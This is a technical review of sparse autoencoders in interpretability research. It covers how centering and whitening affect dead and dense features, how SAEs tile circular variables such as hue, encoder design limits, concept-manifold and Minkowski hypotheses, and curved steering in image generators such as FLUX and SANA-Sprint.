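A feature that is not in use may not be permanently dead. Nitro-1-PixArt has 4,096 patches per image, so the window of 256,000 tokens is equivalent to only about 62 whole images, and a feature for a rare object could easily not activate in that window. The window was the same for all the centres, so this doesn't explain the differences between them.

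In every matched comparison, centering increased the share of features in use, often with almost no change in explained variance. At layer 2 of SANA-Sprint, the mean and the geometric median gave the same explained variance, 0.9958, but 35.0% of features were in use with one and 97.9% with the other. Xu and colleagues trained each SAE once, so chance may account for part of that gap. Choosing a layer by explained variance would also have been misleading, because layer 26 had lower explained variance than layer 2 but more features in use in all 30 matched pairs.

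Having more features in use improved steering mainly when few had been available before. For L1 and JumpReLU, centering improved the average steering gain in 22 of 24 comparisons. For TopK, which already had more than 12,000 usable features at the steered layer, centering made no consistent difference.

### Centering and what it leaves unsolved

Centering adds no computation once the SAE is running, because it only changes the initial value of the learned center. In a middle layer of ESM3, a centered SAE with 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentered one with 8,192 features captured 73. The features gained by centering are therefore useful, at least in that model.

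A few extremely long activations can pull the mean away from the rest, making it a bad centre. In the vision model DINOv3-B, using the mean increased the share of dead features at the start from 57.6% to 91.7%, while using the geometric median reduced it to zero. Simon and colleagues recommend the geometric median for this reason. A similar problem could explain the large gap at layer 2 of SANA-Sprint.

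Subtracting a single average is less suitable for a generator that takes many steps, because the offset grows as the noise falls. Suppose a massive channel is 50 early in the run and 150 late. Subtracting the average of 100 leaves −50 early and +50 late, so the SAE still receives a large offset at each step and may use features to represent the timestep. Yeung and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a separate average for each step, and an SAE that adjusts its input for the timestep can learn to do the same. Xu and colleagues' audit doesn't test for this problem, because both of its models generate images in one step.

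Centering can also hide a factor that is nearly always present. If a factor has strength 1 in 99% of patches and is absent from the rest, subtracting the mean leaves 0.01 where it is present and −0.99 where it is absent. Training then favors a feature for the factor's absence over one for its presence.

Centering also does not prevent features from dying because of training itself. On layer 37 of Stable Diffusion 3.5, a centered SAE with an L1 penalty started with no features dead from the offset, but about 80% died during training when the penalty was strong. Similarly, even the centered JumpReLU SAEs in the audit never had more than 24% of their features in use.

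### Whitening

Centering still leaves many features dead when a few directions contain nearly all the variance, because the features aligned with those directions nearly always have the highest values. The clearest example is Evo1, a DNA model in which 4 of 4,096 directions contain 99% of the variance. Centering reduced the share of features that were dead at the start of training from 96% to 73%.

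Whitening removes this imbalance. It finds the principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations vary independently of one another in the linear sense, and rescales each to a variance of 1:

$$x_{\text{white}} = \Lambda^{-1/2}\,U^\top(x-\mu)$$

The columns of $U$ are the principal components, and $\Lambda$ contains their variances. In Simon and colleagues' tests, whitening left no features dead at the start in any of the models. Rescaling the original channels to equal variance still left 49% of the features dead on Evo1, because channels can vary together.

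Simon and colleagues suggest whitening when the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that matter, is below about 2% of the number of channels. Their results show that following this rule can lead to unnecessary whitening. At layer 4 of Stable Diffusion 3.5, the effective rank was 1.8% of the number of channels, but centering alone eliminated the dead features.

Unnecessary whitening has a downside because it changes what the SAE learns to reconstruct. If one direction has 1,000 times the variance of another, missing the first normally adds 1,000 times as much to the reconstruction error. After whitening, missing either adds the same amount. This helps if the weaker direction represents a small but important detail, but if it is mostly noise, the SAE will use features to reconstruct noise. Partial whitening is a possible compromise. On Evo1, raising each variance to the power 0.4,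 instead of making them all equal, was enough to remove the dead features.

Whitening also uses one set of directions and variances for all activations, so in a many-step generator that set would be a compromise between early and late steps, as a single centre is. Xu and colleagues did not include whitening in any of their five input settings, so it remains unclear whether whitening would bring more of the features at layer 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt into use, or whether those features would represent anything in the image.

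## Features that fire on most inputs

Centering removes one cause of features that fire all the time, because the SAE no longer needs them to reproduce the offset. Trained SAEs still contain features that fire on a large share of inputs, even though training favours sparse codes. These features may be by-products of how the SAE learns, or the network may represent some kinds of information in nearly every activation.

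### Firing rates and the sparsity budget

A feature's firing rate is the share of inputs on which it is active. In an image generator, one input is one patch position at one denoising step. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues call a feature dense if its firing rate is above 10% (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025).

In a TopK SAE, exactly $k$ features fire on each input, so the firing rates of all $n$ features add up to $k$ and average $k/n$. With $k = 64$ and $n = 18{,}432$, the average is 0.35%. If 20 features fire on every input, only 44 of the 64 places are left for features that distinguish one patch from another. The sum also limits how many features can be dense. At most 640 features could each fire on 10% of inputs, and that would leave no places for any others.

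An SAE may still learn always-on features, because training only selects for the set of $k$ features that gives the smallest error. A feature for something that is present in every input and varies a lot, such as brightness, can reduce the error more than a feature for a rare object would in its place.

Dense features are hard to label from their strongest examples, because they usually fire much more weakly. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found a feature that fires on about 30% of tokens. Its value is between 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token of a text and usually far lower elsewhere. The strongest examples clearly suggest the label "first token", but the researchers could find no meaning in the weaker values. They suspect interference from other factors.

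### Drifting towards principal components

When $k$ is large, an SAE can reconstruct well without choosing different features for different inputs. Activations in GPT-2 small have 768 numbers. With $k = 512$, an SAE could use the same 512 highest-variance directions for every token and lose only the other 256. With $k = 32$, the same strategy would lose 736 directions, so the SAE can reconstruct better by choosing features that suit each token.

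This fixed set of directions resembles the principal components of the activations. A component that can be positive or negative needs two features pointing in opposite directions. Each fires on about half of inputs, so the pair accounts for about one active feature per input. An SAE that covered 512 components this way would have 1,024 features, each firing about 50% of the time.

Gao and colleagues looked for solutions with many dense features by measuring the average firing rate of the 768 densest features in each SAE. These solutions began to appear around $k = 256$ and were clear at $k = 512$. At $k = 512$, enlarging the dictionary also improved reconstruction much less than at smaller $k$, as one would expect if the SAE relied on a fixed set of directions. The researchers say the features were noticeably less interpretable, but call this evidence anecdotal.

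Some of this density is unavoidable. With 2,048 features, the average firing rate has to be 12.5% at $k = 256$ and 25% at $k = 512$, whatever the features represent. With 32,768 features, $k = 512$ gives an average of only 1.6%, so a large group of dense features there would be a result of training rather than a consequence of $k$ and the dictionary size.

Automatic explanations can make this problem look like an improvement. Gao and colleagues used one method that describes each feature by the word patterns that activate it. The features of the SAE with $k = 512$ and 2,048 features were easy to explain this way because many of them fired so often. If a feature fires on 60% of tokens, the description "fires on every token" covers all of its activations and is correct for 60% of tokens, but it gives no information about what the feature represents.

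### Dense features that recur

Other dense features look less like by-products. Gao and colleagues compared the densest features of several GPT-2 small SAEs trained in different ways and repeatedly found the same ones. One fires more strongly as a text goes on and is active on about 40% of tokens. Another fires more weakly as a text goes on and is active on about 35%. A language model could use both to track its position in a text, which could explain why they are dense, since every token has a position.

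Sun and colleagues studied dense features in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, mainly using a public set of JumpReLU SAEs. They found that the features tend to come in opposed pairs. For each feature $i$, they computed

$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\;\cos\!\big(e_i,e_j\big)\,\cos\!\big(d_i,d_j\big)$$

where $e$ is a feature's encoder weights and $d$ its decoder direction. If both cosines are −0.96, the score is 0.92. Two near-copies would also score highly, but the researchers checked that high scores came from opposites. Most features with firing rates above 30% scored above 0.9. The same pattern appeared in TopK SAEs and in GPT-2.

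Sun and colleagues interpret an opposed pair of features as one line through activation space, with a feature for each side. Gao and colleagues had also seen such pairs but thought they were a failure of optimisation. In their examples, the less dense feature of each pair never seemed to mean anything, and they suggest that it cancels activations that its partner should not have had. If a pair represents the two sides of one variable, its features should rarely fire together, but one feature can cancel the other only if both fire on the same token. Counting how often both fire on the same token would therefore be a simple test of the two explanations.

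### Removing the dense directions

The main experiment by Sun and colleagues tests whether training produces dense features regardless of what is in the activations. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and found the subspace that its dense features span. They then removed that subspace from every activation,

$$x' = x - QQ^\top x$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span it, and trained a new SAE on the result. For comparison, they trained a third SAE after removing the subspace of an equal number of features that were not dense. They did all this with 16,384 and with 32,768 features.

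A new SAE trained after removing the dense subspace had far fewer dense features, while removing the other subspace did not have this effect. If the training method always produced dense features, it would have formed new ones from the remaining directions. Insufficient training is also an unlikely cause, because the number of dense features levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that dense features depend on something in a particular part of the activations, but it doesn't show that this something is dense. Suppose a plane contains the directions of 20 sparse factors, each present independently on 10% of inputs. At least one is present on about 88% of inputs, and an SAE might cover the plane with four dense features instead of learning all 20 factors. Removing the plane would also remove the factors, so the new SAE would have no dense features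 there. Removing a plane that contained two factors that were always present would give the same result. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some dense features may be noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

The comparison also doesn't control for variance. Dense features probably account for more variance than an equal number of sparse ones, so removing sparse directions with the same total variance would be a stricter control. However, principal components alone are unlikely to explain the dense features. In most layers, one opposed pair reproduced most of the first component, but the other dense features were not concentrated in the top five components. Changing the sparsity or the dictionary size at layer 12 didn't remove that pair or produce many more like it. This differs from the drift in GPT-2 at large $k$.

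Even if the subspace contains truly dense factors, Zhao's rotation argument applies, so the features need not match those factors one to one. Sun and colleagues found a possible example in features that seem to track distance from both the last full stop and the last line break.

### What the dense features do

Sun and colleagues sorted dense features into six classes, using an automatic test for each.

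| Class | Test or typical behaviour | Where found |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Follows distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph: before layer 10; text: all layers |
| Context-binding | Fires on long passages about one of a text's main topics | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Reads directions with little direct effect on the next word | Final layers |
| Alphabet | Promotes or suppresses next words with a certain first letter | Last layer |
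| Meaningful word | Separates nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words | Mainly early layers |
| Principal component | Lies close to the first principal component | Most layers |

The best causal evidence concerns the nullspace features, whose directions barely affect which word the model prefers. One pair of these features was strongly correlated with how uncertain the model's prediction was. Removing the pair's direction made the predictions more certain, but much less so when the researchers froze the scale of the final normalisation. This suggests that a large value along such a direction makes the activation longer, and normalisation then shrinks all the other components. If the length rises by 25%, they fall to 80% of their former size, so the differences between candidate words shrink too. However, some nullspace features had almost no effect when removed, so classifying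 a feature as nullspace doesn't show that it has a function.

Context-binding features seem to have no fixed meaning. In one text, a pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. The researchers steered the model towards one side of a pair and used a second language model to judge which side's passages the continuation resembled. For the 11 most successful pairs, the judgment was inconclusive in 2% to 5% of cases with passages from the same text, but in 53% to 80% with passages from other texts. A method that labels features from their strongest examples across many inputs would miss what such a feature does in any single input.

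The evidence for meaningful-word features is weaker. Single word classes predicted most of these features poorly, and even a combination of several classes predicted many of them only moderately well. The principal-component class describes where a feature's direction lies but doesn't explain what the feature does. The six classes together account for fewer than half of the dense features, so the title's claim that dense features are "not bugs" is well supported for some of them and open for the rest.

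Some researchers have added penalties that make dense features rarer in SAEs. If a dense feature represents text position, the activations still contain that information under such a penalty, so the SAE has to leave it unexplained or divide it among many features that each fire less often. Sun and colleagues suggest reserving part of the SAE for dense subspaces instead.

### Dense codes from sparse data

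The true factors in a real network are unknown, so Plascencia (2026) uses artificial activations in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. Each activation has 64 numbers and is a sum of directions from a set of 256 factors. In the simplest setting, each factor is present with probability 1/32, so an activation contains eight on average. In other settings, some factors can appear only together with a partner, to test when an SAE merges the two.

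The SAEs used ReLU and an L1 penalty. Plascencia trained 200 of them under a protocol fixed in advance, covering 10 of its 165 combinations of settings, and another 3,300 with a faster optimiser to cover all 165. No SAE recovered all the factors or merged a pair of them. The first 200 reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, with an error of at most about a thousandth of the activations' squared length. But their median cosine similarity between a true factor and the closest decoder direction was only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings, below the 0.95 required for recovery.

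Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase. The codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. In the simplest setting, the average feature fired on 48% of inputs, so about 123 features were active when eight factors were present. The count treats every value above $10^{-8}$ as active, so some of these features may have contributed almost nothing. The poor match between directions and factors doesn't depend on that threshold.

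Here the dense features are an artefact, because the factors were sparse by construction. Sun and colleagues' removal experiment would not show this. If the dense features span all 64 dimensions, removing their subspace leaves nothing from which a new SAE could learn dense features.

The problem was difficult but not impossible in principle. The compressed-sensing estimate of $2k\ln(n/k)$ gives 55 dimensions for eight factors out of 256, just below the 64 available. That estimate assumes a much stronger solver than an SAE's one-step encoder, which may explain the failure. Doubling the training time in the best setting with 256 features barely changed the median cosine, from 0.727 to 0.729. Doubling the dictionary to 512 features helped somewhat, raising the share of factors with a close match from 0.1% to 3.6% at one pair of settings.

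These results do not carry over directly to most SAEs on image generators, which use TopK. A TopK SAE with $k = 8$ could never activate 123 features at once. It could still learn the wrong directions, and a much larger $k$ would allow codes this dense. Plascencia did not test TopK or activations from a real model.

### What could be dense in an image generator

Every image patch has a position, a brightness and a noise level, and a diffusion model needs to keep track of all three. An SAE could represent brightness, or a gradual change from top to bottom, with a pair of opposed features. Continuous attributes such as hue may need more than two features.

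Position can also produce dense features without any gradual change. On a 16×16 grid, 60 of the 256 positions lie on the border, so a feature that fires along the whole border of every image fires on 23% of patches. A feature for one row fires on 6%. If an SAE used one feature for the row and another for the column, two features would be active on every patch to encode position, a fifth of those allowed at $k = 10$.

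Noise level varies only if the SAE receives activations from several denoising steps. In a one-step model, the noise level is the same for every input, so it adds to the offset. In a 50-step model, a feature that fires on every patch during the first ten steps and on none afterwards has an overall firing rate of only 20%. Firing rates for multi-step models are therefore more informative when reported for each step.

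Noise may also cause features to fire on most inputs. A diffusion transformer has to predict the noise in each patch, so it may carry that patch's random values through many layers. A 2×2 patch with four numbers per position has 16 of these values, which vary on every input and have no sparse structure. Representing each value with a pair of opposed features would take 32 features, with 16 active at a time. That is a quarter of the active features allowed at $k = 64$.

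Style is different because it applies to whole images. A watercolour feature might fire on every patch of a watercolour, but if only 2% of images are watercolours, it fires on 2% of patches overall. A feature for photographic lighting could be dense simply because most training captions describe photographs.

### Firing rates in image generators

Published settings determine the average firing rate and limit the number of dense features.

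| SAE | Active / total features | Average firing rate | Most features that could reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo, early (Surkov and colleagues) | 10 / 5,120 | 0.2% | 100 |
| SDXL Turbo, best (Surkov and colleagues) | 160 / 5,120 | 3.1% | 1,600 |
| Flux, layer 18 (Shabalin and colleagues) | 64 / 64,000 | 0.1% | 640 |
| SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt (Xu and colleagues) | 64 / 18,432 | 0.35% | 640 |

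These averages give little information about individual features. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, so few features were in use at one layer that each fired on 23% of patches on average, partly because of the offset.

When Surkov and colleagues checked their feature labels for SDXL Turbo's down.2.1 block, they measured how much of each picture a feature covered. The average feature covered more than 10% of the picture in 0.3% of unrelated images and more than 30% in 0.1%. It passed those thresholds in 40% and 27% of images generated from captions that matched its label. Most features therefore seem to fire selectively but to cover a large area when they do.

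Such averages could easily miss a few always-on features. The figures for unrelated images come from a sample of 100. If that means 100 features, none of them was always on, because even one would have raised the average for the largest area to 1%. But if 20 of the block's 5,120 features were always on, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about two times in three. A list of the highest firing rates would show whether the block has any.

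A small $k$ doesn't rule out a drift towards principal components. Shabalin and colleagues found that most of the variance in Flux's residual stream lies in the first few dozen components. An SAE with $k = 64$ can use all of these on every patch, although 64 is only 2% of the 3,072 dimensions. In GPT-2, the drift began when $k$ was about a third of the dimensions. Without normalisation, more than 99% of the features in Shabalin and colleagues' SAEs were dead, even when the SAE explained over 60% of the variance. Fewer than 1,000 features were active, so with $k = 64$ their average firing rate would have been above 6%.

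Shabalin and colleagues addressed this by whitening the activations, which reduced the share of dead features to below 30%. Whitening also makes a fixed set of directions much less useful, because any 64 directions then contain only 2% of the variance. But the features that survived without normalisation seemed interpretable, so they may not have been just principal components. The researchers suggest that the high-variance directions could represent noise, position or information from the CLIP encoder, but they did not test these possibilities.

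The studies of image generators that report firing rates, or give enough numbers to calculate them, do not show whether features that fire on most inputs are artefacts or have a function in the generator. For example, it is unclear whether features for borders and corners are artefacts of TopK or reflect position information in the generator's activations. Removing the position directions from the activations and training a new SAE would show whether the features depend on that information. Removing the same directions while the generator runs, and checking whether the layout changes, would test whether the generator uses it.

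## Representations that are not sums of a few directions

A brightness feature may fire on most patches, but it still represents a quantity that increases along one direction. Hue is circular, so it doesn't increase along one direction. If a generator stores hue as a ring, an SAE can reconstruct it almost perfectly with features that fire rarely and have clear labels, even though no single feature matches the variable the generator uses.

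### Hue as a circle

Suppose a network stores hue as an angle $h$ on a circle of radius 1, in two of its dimensions:

$$x = (\cos h,\ \sin h)$$

Hues can be arranged in a circle, so two coordinates describe each hue exactly. This code is small but dense, because both coordinates are non-zero for nearly every hue. Rotating the axes doesn't make it sparser, since rotating a circle doesn't change its shape.

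Suppose an SAE covers the circle with $n$ evenly spaced directions and can use only one at a time. The hardest hue to reconstruct lies midway between two neighbouring directions, at an angle of $\pi/n$ from each. The best multiple of either direction leaves a squared error of $\sin^2(\pi/n)$ times the squared length of $x$.

| Features $n$ | Worst squared error | Explained variance | Firing rate of each feature |
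|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 82% | 25% |
| 8 | 15% | 95% | 12.5% |
| 32 | 1% | 99.7% | 3.1% |

With 32 features, each fires on about 11° of the hue ring. Someone looking at the strongest examples might label one feature "orange" and its neighbour "amber", and both labels would be accurate. But each feature covers only a small part of one continuous variable, and the list of 32 labels doesn't show that the network stores hue with two numbers.

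If the SAE can use two features at a time, the error disappears, because any hue between two neighbouring directions is a sum of the two with positive weights. Four features are then enough, one for each end of the two axes. But 32 features spaced evenly around the circle also reconstruct it exactly, with a lower L1 penalty. For a hue midway between two active directions an angle $\delta$ apart, the coefficients add up to $1/\cos(\delta/2)$, which is 1.41 for four features and 1.005 for 32. With 32 features, a TopK SAE can also drop one of the two active features with an error of at most 1% and use that slot for something else. Perfect reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the SAE has found the two coordinates.

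Tiling takes many more features when a variable has more dimensions. If only one feature is active at a time, an SAE needs more than 400 features to cover a sphere as finely as 32 cover a circle. Two separate circular variables need 64 features if the network adds their representations together, but 1,024 if it represents each combination separately.

### What each encoder can isolate

An SAE's design limits which arrangements of concepts its features can pick out. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, derive these limits from the encoder's nonlinearity. They describe ReLU as replacing the encoder's output with the closest vector that has no negative entries. TopK does the same, but allows at most $k$ non-zero entries. From this they work out each feature's receptive field, the set of activations on which it fires.

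For ReLU and JumpReLU, a feature's receptive field is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A feature can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. If pale red lies on the straight line between grey and strong red, no feature can isolate it, because any half-space that contains pale red also contains at least one of the other two.

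TopK keeps only the features with the largest activations, so a feature's receptive field depends mostly on angle. On the hue circle with $k = 1$ and no biases, each feature covers a wedge of hues and fires whether the colour is pale or strong. To fire only on the same narrow arc, a JumpReLU feature needs a threshold of 0.995, and at 90% saturation none of the 32 features would reach it. TopK's weakness is that the number of active features is fixed.

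The researchers tested both limits on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters far from the origin and others closer in, where no straight line could separate them from the rest. They scored features with F1, which is 1 if a feature fires on every point in a cluster and on no other points. ReLU and JumpReLU reached 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both.

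The other test used five clusters in 128 dimensions. The points in each cluster varied equally in 6, 14, 30, 62 or 126 directions at once, so each cluster was a dense code of known size. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the number of directions. ReLU and JumpReLU used more features for clusters with more directions and did well on nearly all of them.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE without these two limits, called SpaDE. Each feature has a landmark $w_i$ in the space of activations, and the encoder uses squared distances to the landmarks instead of dot products:

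$$z = \text{sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\,\|x-w_i\|^2\big)$$

Sparsemax returns the vector closest to its input whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. With $\lambda = 1$ and squared distances of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.5, the code is (0.65, 0.35, 0). The number of active features can vary. A feature's receptive field can be a small region bounded on all sides.

SpaDE reached an F1 score of 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. It also had the most class-specific features when SAEs with 200 features were trained on activations from the image encoder DINOv2, using photographs from ten classes. It had a perfect score for a few of those classes, such as gas pumps and French horns.

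These results are good evidence that the choice of SAE affects what researchers find. They are weaker evidence that SpaDE would suit a generator, because the researchers designed the artificial data around the two properties SpaDE handles and tested only mutually exclusive concepts. A real patch can be orange, furry and near the top of the picture at once. SpaDE would also still produce tiles rather than coordinates. On the hue circle, its landmarks would lie around the ring and each feature would cover an arc.

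### Curved concepts in a sparse dictionary

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) extends the linear representation hypothesis to variables of any shape. It models an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds. A manifold here is a structure with few dimensions that can be curved, such as a ring or a bent sheet. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray.

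An SAE captures a manifold, by their definition, if one small group of features $S$ reconstructs every point on it:

$$\Big\|x-\sum_{i\in S} z_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|\le\varepsilon$$

The group may have no more features than the manifold spans dimensions, which is two for the hue circle. Alternatively, the features may tile the manifold, with different features covering different regions. These regions may hardly overlap, which the researchers call shattering, or many features may fire together with partly redundant roles, which they call dilution.

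An ideal sparse solver provably captures a $k$-dimensional manifold if $k$ of the directions span its subspace, the reconstruction is good enough and no two directions in the dictionary overlap by more than $1/(2k-1)$. This is the coherence condition from compressed sensing. For a circle, the limit is 1/3. A dictionary with non-negative codes can't meet this limit for a circle centred on the origin, because two directions with positive weights reach only the wedge between them. Covering the whole circle takes at least three directions in the plane, and some pair of them must overlap by at least 0.5. The guarantee can still apply if the circle lies to one side of the origin.

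To see what trained SAEs do, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about $k = 4$ active features. With fewer, they split manifolds among unrelated groups, and with more, many redundant features fired at each point.

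They then trained five SAE designs on the language model Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For concepts such as days, years, temperatures and colours, they added features one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed the concept's manifold. The score levelled off only once the group had many more features than the manifold had dimensions, so these SAEs had diluted the concepts. Some year features fired on every tenth year, tracking the last digit, while others tracked the decade.

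Tiling would also explain the familiar problem of two training runs learning dictionaries that don't match, since the runs can place the tiles differently and reconstruct equally well. On the hue circle, if one run's tiles lie halfway between the other's, the closest directions from the two runs have a cosine similarity of 0.92 with eight tiles and 0.995 with 32. The mismatch is therefore visible mainly when the tiles are coarse.

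The researchers argue that a tiled dictionary has not lost the variable, because an SAE that reconstructs well must preserve the shape of the activations. The difficulty is finding which features belong together. Similar decoder directions are a poor guide, since tiles on opposite sides of a ring point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues use firing patterns instead. They set $s_i$ to 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

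$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each feature fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two features fire together more often than expected given the rest of the code, and negative if they do so less often. Red and green tiles almost never fire on the same patch, so their coupling should be strongly negative. Features with a large coupling of either sign are placed in the same group.

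On Llama, this method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a possible new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. The comparison with other grouping methods used only three known concepts, with three features each. The researchers call the method an unreliable workaround.

Checking which features rarely fire together may be a harder way to find parts of one variable in an image generator. Features for sky and fur also rarely fire together, but they aren't parts of one variable. The check also needs a lot of data when features are rare. In a dictionary with 64 of 18,432 features active, two independent features with average firing rates would fire together on about 1.2 of every 100,000 patches, so a sample of that size would be too small to show whether they fire together less often than chance.

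### Signs of a partly dense code in DINOv2

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of this problem in a vision model, DINOv2. DINOv2 is an image encoder, not a generator, so its activations may be organised quite differently from those of a diffusion model, though the two share some parts, such as image patches, attention layers and a residual stream.

The researchers trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2's final activations, which have 768 numbers per token. On average, eight features were active at a time, and the SAE explained more than 88% of the variance. To make the dictionary more stable, they required every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations.

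Three of the features fired weakly across the whole dataset and indicated whether a patch was at the left, right or bottom of the image. In separate tests, linear classifiers could read a patch's exact grid position up to layer 8, but in the last layers only a two-dimensional plane of position information remained. This code for position is dense because every patch has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. It is also nearly flat, so a few dense features can describe it well.

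Other signs were less direct. Many decoder directions overlapped more than random directions would, and the dictionary used some parts of the space much more than others. Some pairs of directions were nearly opposite and had opposite meanings, such as white and black shirts. Within a single image, the patch activations formed a connected cloud with few dimensions, even after the researchers removed position information.

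None of these signs rules out sparse factors. Feature splitting also produces clusters of similar directions, and an SAE that minimises squared error will put more features where the activations vary most, as the researchers point out. Each opposed pair could be the two ends of one variable. The always-on position features are the clearest evidence of density.

Fel and colleagues propose a different picture, the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It takes its name from the Minkowski sum, the set of all points one gets by adding a point from one shape to a point from another. In their account, the model has several groups of landmarks, such as one for animals, one for colours and one for textures. An activation takes a weighted average within each of a few groups and adds the results:

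$$x=\sum_{g\in G}\sum_j a_{gj}\,\ell_{gj},\qquad a_{gj}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j a_{gj}=1$$

Here $\ell_{gj}$ is landmark $j$ of group $g$, and $G$ contains the groups in use. A patch might be mostly "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colours and "fluffy" among the textures. A concept is then a region around a landmark, and its weight can't exceed 1. An edit should therefore stop at the rabbit landmark, because anything beyond it is outside the range the model uses, whereas the linear view sets no limit on how much of the rabbit direction one can add. That could explain why strong steering damages outputs, but so could the unfamiliar activations that any large edit creates.

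The main theoretical argument comes from attention. Each attention head returns a weighted average of value vectors, with weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads. The output therefore has exactly the form of the equation, and the same is true in a generator's attention layers. However, the value vectors are computed from the image being processed, so they change from one image to the next. The argument shows that attention naturally produces averages and sums, but not that the model has a fixed set of landmarks shared by all images.

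The experiments are suggestive at best. In one, straight lines between two patch activations soon left the region where real activations lie, while paths through a nearest-neighbour graph stayed close to it. But those paths go from one real activation to the next, so they are almost guaranteed to stay close.

In another test, weighted averages of ten landmarks per image reconstructed the patches with less error than the SAE did. The small number suggests that each image has its own ten landmarks. If so, the comparison favours the landmarks, because the SAE has to use the same dictionary for all images. According to the paper, several other geometries could produce the same results.

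Even if the hypothesis is right, one layer's activations may not be enough to recover the groups. For example, a regular hexagon can be the Minkowski sum of either two triangles or three line segments, and you can't tell which from the hexagon alone. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to decide between such alternatives.

### Colour and gradual attributes in generators

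There are few direct measurements in image generators, and the clearest are of the compressed image rather than the denoising network's activations. Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025), in *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models*, encoded 300 plain-coloured images with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and averaged each encoded image over all positions. Three principal components contained more than 99% of the variance. One mostly followed brightness, and the other two arranged the hues in a rough circle.

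In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026) found a similar structure in FLUX.1. Three components contained all the variance among 400 plain colours, to the precision they report. Lightness runs along one axis, hue is the angle around it and saturation is the distance from it. The compressed images of SD3.5, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image have a similar arrangement. Hue also forms a closed loop in vision-language models, according to *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026).

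Plain colours need three dimensions, as expected, since a pixel has three numbers. The space is flat, so three linear coordinates describe colour, and hue is an angle in the plane of two of them. Every patch has some value on all three coordinates. An SAE could represent them with six features in three opposed pairs, or tile the space with many features that look like separate colours.

Pach and colleagues also changed colours during generation, using only this geometry. Rotating a hue differs from adding a fixed vector because the required change depends on the starting colour. In their examples, adding the same vector to every patch too late could destroy texture, and rotating the hue very early, when the patches were still mostly noise, had little effect. They combined the two methods at step 9 of 50. With no colour in the prompt, this raised accuracy from 9% to 72% on a test of whether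 objects have a requested colour, compared with 79% when the prompt named the colour. For more finely specified colours in natural images, a version that edited only the object missed the target hue by 14° on average, compared with 30° for prompting.

These edits change the compressed image between steps. A diffusion transformer takes in that image through a linear map, so the three coordinates must enter the network in flat form, mixed with noise. This does not show whether the middle layers, where researchers usually train SAEs, keep them in that form.

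*Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) studies the space of noisy images together with the U-Net's bottleneck, and describes directions that are valid only near a given point instead of one fixed set for the whole space. In models trained on aligned images, such as centred faces, these local directions were similar at different timesteps, and similar prompts also gave similar structures. This gives some support for sharing a dictionary across timesteps in such models, but it doesn't show how individual variables curve.

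Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, measured such curves in the update from block 18 of FLUX.1-schnell, the layer that Surkov and colleagues also chose. For each attribute, they wrote prompts for five ordered levels, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, and generated all five images from the same noise. They subtracted the average over the five levels to remove what the images had in common, then plotted the main components of what remained. The middle levels lay well off the straight line between the two extremes.

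They then replaced the fixed steering direction with a curve. Their method, KANSteer, learns an encoder $e$ that gives each activation a single coordinate, and a curve $\gamma$ that maps coordinates back to activations. To move by an amount $\alpha$, it adds

$$\nu_\alpha(x)=\gamma(e(x)+\alpha)-\gamma(e(x))$$

If the curve is a straight line, the method is the same as ordinary steering. With one-step FLUX.1-schnell, the curve raised directional CLIP, which measures whether an image changes in the way the text describes, from 0.108 to 0.170. It lowered FID, a distance between two sets of images, from 47.9 to 28.6. Steering along a fixed direction tended to leave the attribute unchanged and then switch it abruptly to the other extreme, while steering along the curve produced the intermediate levels. The same curves also worked in four-step generation and on FLUX.1-dev.

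This is good evidence against representing an attribute like curliness with one direction, but it doesn't refute sparse features. Suppose that straight, wavy and curly hair are three separate factors with perpendicular directions of length 1. The point for wavy hair is 1.22 away from the line between the other two, which are only 1.41 apart. The path through the three points bends sharply, even though each point needs only one active feature. Five levels are also too few to distinguish a continuous curve from a chain of separate factors, since a smooth curve can pass through any five points. Comparing the curve with a small set of SAE features, one for each level, would test the sparse account more directly.

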